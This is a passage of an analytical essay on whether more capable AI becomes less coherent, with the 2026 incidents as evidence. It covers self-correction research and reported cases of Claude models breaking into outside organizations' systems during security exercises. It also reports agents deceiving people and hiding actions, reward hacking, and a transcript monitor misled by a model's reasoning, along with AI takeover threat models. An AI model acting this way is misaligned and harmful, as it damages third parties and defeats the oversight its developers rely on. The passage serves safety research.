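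Such a cascade counts as bias only if it goes the same way in every run. Suppose each run drifts at its own constant rate, and these rates have a mean of 0.01 per step and a standard deviation of 0.02. Variance then also grows with the square of T, and after 1,000 steps error-incoherence is 0.80, compared with 0.09 when every run has the same drift. Each run drifts steadily in its own direction, like the coding agent whose forty files all rested on one misreading. High variance on long tasks can therefore occur even when behaviour within each run is very persistent.

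Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

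To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave models made-up conversation histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models lasted more turns but were no less prone to this effect. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. The result supports both sides, since greater size did not stop errors from causing more errors, but training models to reason did.

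### Can models repair their own mistakes?

Good enough error correction can keep noise from accumulating at all. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a model that saw only what it needed for that move. They kept asking for answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and threw out badly formatted answers, which are often a sign of faulty reasoning.

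If a model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If p is 0.9 and the winning move must lead by 8 votes, voting picks a wrong move about once in 43 million moves, so the whole puzzle would come out right about 98 percent of the time. But if p is 0.4, the same vote picks the right move only 4 percent of the time, because voting removes variance but makes a mistake that most votes share almost certain.

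Meyerson and colleagues partly avoid the problem that agents can't undo their actions by having agents vote on each move before making it. However, they defined the steps in advance, and few real jobs divide into a million small questions with clear answers.

Without such a scheme, models are much worse at noticing and fixing mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made at least one error in 79 percent of its runs on one set of multi-turn tool-use tasks and 96 percent on another. It later recovered from only 19 percent of its faulty steps. That is a small model, and larger ones may recover more often. The experiment aimed to train agents to recover, so developers are already trying to remove this weakness.

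It is also unclear whether stronger models are better at correcting themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports an older comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8 percent of its errors without outside help. The strongest model in the comparison started at 94 percent and fixed only 16.7 percent of its errors. The lower rate may not mean that the stronger model was worse at self-correction, because its few errors were probably harder to spot. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 would still have been wrong on about 25 percent of the questions after correction, and the stronger model on 5 percent.

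Long tasks make errors harder to find. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge each step in records of agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' ability to find the first error fell more sharply than their ability to judge individual steps. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering declined much less than one that didn't.

Self-correction can also make errors more consistent without making them rarer. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), another survey, warns that when a model repeatedly reviews its own work, it may settle more firmly on an early mistake. If it judges the work by an imperfect score, it may improve the score while moving away from what its users wanted.

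All of this concerns mistakes in a task. A capable agent might also notice that its goals conflict and reorganize itself, as Sohl-Dickstein allows. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that this repair takes effort that could go directly toward the agent's goals. Suppose an agent wastes 20 percent of its time and could cut this to 5 percent by reorganizing itself for 100 hours. If it has 1,000 hours in total, the repair raises its useful time from 800 hours to 855. If it has only 200 hours, the repair cuts its useful time from 160 hours to 95. The commenter expected agents with unbounded goals to put the most effort into their own coherence early on. The paperclip machine, which has such a goal, would therefore have more reason to reorganize itself than an agent with a modest job to finish.

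People might also make AI systems more coherent. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that anyone who comes to understand the inside of an AI will find "an incredible mess" that is inefficient and sometimes self-defeating. Untangling it well enough to aim the system at a chosen goal would also make the system faster and more accurate. On this view, incoherence wastes capability, so anyone who wants a more capable system has a reason to remove it.

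### What developers and customers select for

Companies have a strong incentive to make models that can finish long tasks, because small gains in reliability pay off enormously. If each step succeeds with probability p and one failure ruins the task, Sinha and colleagues show that a model reaches a success rate s on tasks of about

ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At a success rate of one half, raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent lengthens the task from 69 steps to 693.

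Customers add to the pressure for coherence. Suppose one model could do 100 jobs a day but wastes half its effort working against itself, while a less able model could do 80 but wastes only a quarter. The first finishes 50 jobs and the second 60, so a customer who pays per finished job will choose the second. Developers who keep whichever version finishes the most work also select for coherence, even if they never measure it.

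One commenter on RobertM's post conceded that some kinds of intelligence could grow without long-term coherence. A system might solve familiar problems in every field but be unable to break a new problem down into familiar ones. The commenter thought this hardly mattered, because the AI industry explicitly wants systems that can do both.

Organizations that survive may also be unusually coherent, since those that work against themselves tend to fail. Sohl-Dickstein suggested checking whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of equal intelligence, but nobody appears to have done so.

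But selecting agents for finishing tasks favours coherence within each task much more than it favours a single goal across all of them. An agent can build a shop's website and then audit a hospital's accounts, and do both well, without a larger aim that connects the two. Another commenter argued that people, too, get better at each project they take up while becoming interested in new ones that need not fit with the old. The commenter had seen no good analysis showing that capable minds tend towards a single grand project. The paperclip machine needs such a project, so even very strong commercial pressure for reliable agents isn't enough to produce supercoherence.

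Sohl-Dickstein's reply that companies put no meaningful pressure on how error divides into bias and variance is only partly convincing. Efforts to reduce total error achieve most where the error is largest. In the uncorrected illustration above, the total error after 1,000 steps is 110. Removing all the noise would cut it to 100, while removing the drift would cut it to 10, so a developer who looked only at the total would still have a good reason to reduce the bias first. Some training also reduces variance fairly directly. Hägele and colleagues cite research on "sharpening", in which a model learns to concentrate its probability on its best answers, though they find that plenty of variance remains in reasoning models.

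In the reply, Sohl-Dickstein also defends only the forecast about failures, since he agrees that smarter models will get better at what they were trained to do. If a model completes 99 percent of its long jobs, its overall behaviour fits its goals very well, even if its failures are erratic. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 hypothesis, which covers all of a system's behaviour.

### When the objective itself is wrong

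Training a model to optimize an objective helps only if the objective is the right one. Training reduces variance and Bias(mesa), the bias from failing to meet the training objective, but it doesn't reduce Bias(spec), the error in the objective itself.

Bias(spec) stays the same because training compares a model's behaviour only with the objective, and nothing in the process checks whether the objective matches the designers' intentions. For example, if customers give higher ratings to flattery, more training makes a model better at flattery.

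An invented example shows how quickly Bias(spec) could dominate the error, as Hägele and colleagues fear. Suppose the objective contributes a squared bias of 0.01, the model has no other bias, and its variance starts at 1 and falls tenfold with each generation. Over four generations, error-incoherence is 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and then 0.09. The model looks like a hot mess for the first two generations, but by the fourth, nearly all its remaining error comes from competently pursuing a slightly wrong objective.

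The two kinds of bias can also cancel out. In the earlier garage example, the training data gave 103 minutes for a repair that took 100. A weak model that guesses three minutes below its training target is right on average. As it learns to match the data, it improves on the training objective, but its average answer rises to 103 and its squared bias relative to the true time grows from 0 to 9.

If the other two parts shrink to zero on a fixed task, even a tiny error in the objective would eventually outweigh them. In practice, variance may never reach zero if people keep giving better models harder work. The balance between consistent and inconsistent failures in future systems would then depend on how fast tasks get harder compared with how fast models improve, and on how often designers get the objective wrong. The 2026 experiments could not measure how often that happens, because Hägele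 and colleagues chose tasks whose objectives they believed were essentially right.

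## How dangerous is a system that is capable but incoherent?

If the hot mess hypothesis is true, AI systems behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, meaning that their behaviour fits one consistent set of goals less well. Coherence has that meaning here, except where the text names the narrower error-incoherence. Such systems would not behave like the paperclip machine, but they could still be dangerous. The danger depends largely on how much power they gain as they lose coherence, and on how many people use them.

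### The accident picture

Sohl-Dickstein expects the harm from incoherent systems to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation rather than a threat to humanity's existence. If a valve sticks and an operator misreads a dial, a chemical plant can explode and kill people, but no one intended the explosion or will try to cause more at other plants.

He also thinks failures caused by incoherence are less likely to surprise people. A supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests, and only then turn on people. Incoherence would be "obvious at every stage of development".

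As he argued in his reply to RobertM, the bad behaviour of incoherent systems should also be less likely to add up across copies or over time. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each put one unit of effort into an unwanted aim. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 10,000 units. If each pushes in a random direction, most of the effort cancels out and the total is typically about 100, the square root of the number of copies.

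Sohl-Dickstein listed AI dangers that he found at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons. He did not conclude that people should stop working on alignment, and he later said that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible.

One reader doubted that incoherence would always be obvious, and asked whether it had been obvious at every stage of developing DALL-E 2, an image generator. The reader also pointed out that a clever, supercoherent system could pretend to be incoherent. If so, visible incoherence would not prove that a system has no hidden aim.

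### People and amoebas

The essayist gwern replied to the 2023 post with a parody in which amoebas conclude that they have little to fear from a human with the wrong goal, because they have evidence that smarter creatures are less coherent. The danger they dismiss is that a powerful enough human, asked to maximize a food factory's output, might kill amoebas in huge numbers with bleach and soap and cover the Earth with crops. People already kill amoebas whenever they clean a kitchen, usually without noticing, and the amoebas' greater coherence does not protect them. As gwern also points out, the survey's raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws still bind them.

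The parody is a little unfair to Sohl-Dickstein. It attributes to him the premise that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one, but he says plainly that incoherent systems can do damage. The comparison is also limited, because amoebas are still thriving. Larger species have fared worse. Hunters and farmers with many separate aims wiped out the passenger pigeon within decades, though nobody set out to exterminate it.

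gwern's more important point is about what the argument needs to show. A defensible version would say that an incoherent agent is less likely to harm weaker ones than its power alone would suggest. Then we need to know how much less likely, and whether incoherence grows fast enough to offset the growth in power. The 2023 survey cannot answer this, because it only put entities in order. The same ranking would result whether coherence fell slightly or almost to nothing.

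An analogy with insurance shows how total risk can grow even as results look steadier in relative terms. Suppose the cost of each contract varies independently, with a standard deviation of $1,000. The total cost of 100 contracts then has a standard deviation of $10,000, or $100 per contract. With 10,000 contracts, the standard deviation falls to $10 per contract but rises to $100,000 in total. An insurer that wants to avoid losing a given sum is therefore worse off with more contracts. gwern thinks powerful agents are similar, because their worst outcomes can become more destructive even if some other trend partly offsets their power.

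### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded that a smarter system might be less coherent and still better at getting what it wants. He proposed a rough formula:

Effective capability ≈ total capability × the fraction of it that the system applies coherently.

The numbers below are invented.

| Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|
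| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 |

The system in the second row wastes 70 percent of its capability but still achieves more than three times as much as the more coherent system in the first row. If capability increases tenfold, the system becomes less effective only if its coherence falls by more than a factor of ten. More generally, if the coherent fraction shrinks in proportion to C^(−α), where C is total capability, then effective capability is proportional to C^(1 − α), which grows with C as long as α is less than 1. The hot mess hypothesis requires only that α be greater than 0, so it can be true while systems become steadily more dangerous.

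The product of capability and coherence can overstate what an incoherent system can do. If a ten-stage plan collapses whenever the system gets distracted, a system that stays on the plan at each stage with probability 0.9 finishes about 35 percent of the time, while one with probability 0.3 finishes about once in 170,000 attempts. But if the systems can return to the plan after each distraction, the second only takes three times as long as the first. The protection that incoherence offers therefore depends on whether distractions ruin earlier work, and on whether anybody uses the delay to intervene.

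The product can also understate the danger, because it includes only effort that serves the system's goals. In the table, the first system misdirects 1 unit of capability and the second misdirects 70. Some of that misdirected capability may have no effect, but some may do damage as a side effect, like the bleach in the kitchen.

Another commenter on the 2023 post suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with this product in the classic arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would then withstand Sohl-Dickstein's objection. The substitution does repair the step about effectiveness, since a system that scores highly on the product is by definition good at achieving its goals. But it makes an earlier step, that AI is approaching the dangerous level, harder to establish. Higher exam scores would no longer be enough to show this, because a model can know a great deal and still fail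 to use that knowledge.

Some measurements already come close to capturing capability and coherence together. METR's time horizons, for example, reflect lost coherence as well as lack of skill, and they have still grown quickly. Reducing a forecast based on them to account for incoherence would therefore count the effect twice. gwern raised the same problem when asking whether existing estimates of power already include the effect. Sohl-Dickstein agrees that researchers should measure effective capability directly.

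### Would human-level coherence be enough?

Several critics think supercoherence doesn't matter because ordinary human coherence would be enough for a takeover. Humans control the fate of other species without sharing a single goal. Nobody coordinates how humanity treats chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only where people leave them room.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on people's ratings of their answers, defines a takeover in similar terms. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots" in the sense that humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a single person trying to stop the US military. This definition does not require the systems to be more united than humanity is.

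One reader imagined giving the US Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. Congress would still be a hot mess, but it would probably protect its power and gather resources, because both help with most of its conflicting aims. However, the example assumes Congress already has this power, while an AI would first have to gain it against resistance. Groups of people with ordinary failings have overthrown governments, so a system that was as coherent as they were and far more capable could also take power.

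A somewhat disorganized system could still win if the people resisting it are more disorganized. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". It could also leave the public unsure whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it.

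Sohl-Dickstein's best answer to these critics is that coherence may keep falling past the human level. His raters judged the models of early 2023 to be about as incoherent as people but much less intelligent, so if coherence kept falling as intelligence rose, superhuman models would be less coherent than any person. But the comparison between models and people was among the least reliable parts of the survey, and models have since become much better at finishing long tasks.

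### A harmful act in one run out of 10,000

Incoherent efforts tend to cancel each other out, but the harm they cause often remains. If a model deletes a hospital's records in one run out of 10,000, behaving well in the other 9,999 does not restore them.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 runs of a task, at random. The error is almost all variance, as with the rare safety failure in the earlier example, and its error-incoherence is 0.9999. Yet a million runs would produce about 100 harmful actions. If customers ran the model a hundred times as often while its developer made the failure ten times rarer, there would be about 1,000.

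Whether those actions amount to a catastrophe depends on how bad each one is and whether they build on one another. A hundred unwanted emails are a nuisance, but a hundred intrusions into power stations could be a disaster even if no two had the same purpose. A powerful system could cause a disaster with a single act.

Failures this rare are not obvious during development. The chance of seeing at least one in n independent test runs is

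1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the failure rate. With p at 1 in 10,000, a thousand runs reveal the problem only about 10 percent of the time, and it takes about 30,000 runs to reach 95 percent. From the other direction, a thousand runs without a failure leave open a rate of up to about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That could mean 3,000 harmful acts in a million runs. Testing catches frequent erratic behaviour easily, as Sohl-Dickstein says, but his claim fails for rare erratic behaviour in a widely used system.

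A failure can also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful every time it faces a certain kind of impossible task, and one job in 10,000 contains such a task. Users would see about 100 harmful acts in a million jobs, the same as with the random failure. Testers would find the problem the first time they ran a task of that kind, however few ordinary tasks they had run.

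Investigators can tell a random failure from a triggered one by repeating the job that went wrong. The random failure would almost never recur, whereas the triggered one would recur every time and have an error-incoherence of 0. Error-incoherence is useful for this, although it doesn't show whether the model has a goal of its own.

Neither method works reliably if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A scheming model would have a reason to do this deliberately.

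### The intrusions of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which each had to find a hidden piece of information on a test machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

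Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models often described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have used the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 looks most like an industrial accident. The model accidentally cut off its own access to the test machine, recognized that the exercise had become impossible, and tried to give up, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for a way to finish and broke into a third party's system. The model was like a worker who can't find the emergency stop, though a careful worker would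 not have broken into someone else's system.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a more consistent mistake. In all four of its runs, it took the same real company for the exercise's fictional one, which had a nearly identical name. Anthropic selected these runs because they went wrong, so they don't show how often the mistake occurs, but the repetition shows that it wasn't a one-off. The model knew the company was real and assumed it had permission. When researchers replayed part of the run with a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system fell from about 69 to 23 percent. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The mistake therefore owed much to the model's false belief that it had permission, which it never checked.

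Better information did much less to stop Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worried Anthropic most. At one point in its run, when given stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped that line of attack, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein had observed in 2023 that language models' unexpected behaviour changes with small details, but this behaviour persisted through some large changes.

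The model's stated beliefs were much less coherent than its actions. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run piece by piece, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. When it admitted under questioning that its actions might do harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it went back to claiming it was certain that everything was simulated. The model's changing account of the world did not get in the way of the task and made it easier to continue.

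A fixed aim does not fully explain the model's persistence, though. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity built up a kind of momentum. The reminder's effect would not fade so quickly in an agent with a stable goal and a stable respect for rules.

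In the remaining incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing the name of a real company. In replays of the incident, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. But if the same reasons kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Harmful behaviour was the usual outcome, so variation between runs saved the company from further damage.

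In most of the harmful conduct in these incidents, the models consistently pursued the exercise they had been assigned, without proper regard for anybody outside it. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. Configuration errors gave the models the opportunity, as in an industrial accident, but these were not ordinary accidents, because the models then spent hours working around obstacles.

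### How rare were the failures?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four. Seven runs out of 481 million is a tiny fraction, but most of the other runs presented no comparable opportunity. In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. This pattern is much closer to the triggered failure described above than to the random one.

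If we treat those 150 runs as repeats of one task and record only whether severe harm occurred, error-incoherence equals the share of runs without severe harm. Mythos 5 scores 0.18. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 31 and 33 percent of runs, so they score 0.69 and 0.67. They score as more incoherent because they avoid severe harm more often, so a higher score is better here.

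The rates are uncertain, and they are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the automated auditor that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also claimed, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. This belief seems to have made the models behave worse, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

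Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none of them gave the model a task with no permitted solution in a setting that showed signs of being both simulated and real. The company has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a separate case during its own tests in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned actions that AI agents directed at real people and organizations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knew, did no real-world harm.

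At that rate, 50 independent runs under the same conditions would include at least one bad run about 99 percent of the time. Failures this common are easy to find once somebody tests the right situation with open internet access, but a test with that access can itself harm outsiders.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano used the AISI case as an example in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

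He is concerned about how companies train models. Training on people's ratings rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as helping them, and models are learning to game the grading. In his example, a Claude agent tried to deceive people who stood in the way of its task, and to hide what it had done, rather than give up. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but its assessment does not cover this incident.

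Lying to get past an obstacle requires a fair amount of coherence within a run, because the agent has to keep its aim in view, work out what the other person believes, and act to change that belief. It does not require the agent to keep the same aim in later runs. The example is therefore good evidence that a model can pursue an assigned task by harmful means, but much weaker evidence that many models would pursue a common goal for long enough to take control.

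Sohl-Dickstein's argument about copies covers only goals that nobody trained into them, but training teaches every copy to seek high scores. The copies might conflict because each would seek its own high score, but all of them could gain from controlling the people or programs that grade them. Their efforts would therefore not cancel out as neatly as in the example with random directions.

### What should researchers work on?

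Hägele and colleagues recommend worrying relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified goals, and less about constraining a perfect optimizer. They reason that if capable models rarely settle on a wrong goal of their own, most of the remaining consistent wrong behaviour will come from objectives that developers chose badly.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover is far more likely than Sohl-Dickstein did in 2023, but his account of the danger leads to much the same priority. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will be a hot mess can therefore agree that companies should stop rewarding models for cheating.

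The 2026 incidents support this, though not conclusively. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models are more prone than others to break out of their test environments, but it has not confirmed a cause. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face, none of eight Claude production models attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack its rewards attacked in 38 percent of runs.

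Developers can also reward models for stopping. Anthropic had built exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded for accepting failure, but it left them out of training for the released version of Mythos 5, a decision it now calls a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a comparison version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1.

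If the accident picture is even partly right, however, better training objectives are not enough. A model with the correct objective may still fail at random in one run out of 10,000, and the remedy is the kind of engineering that protects chemical plants: isolation, independent alarms and a working way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

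Monitors also have to be independent of the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.
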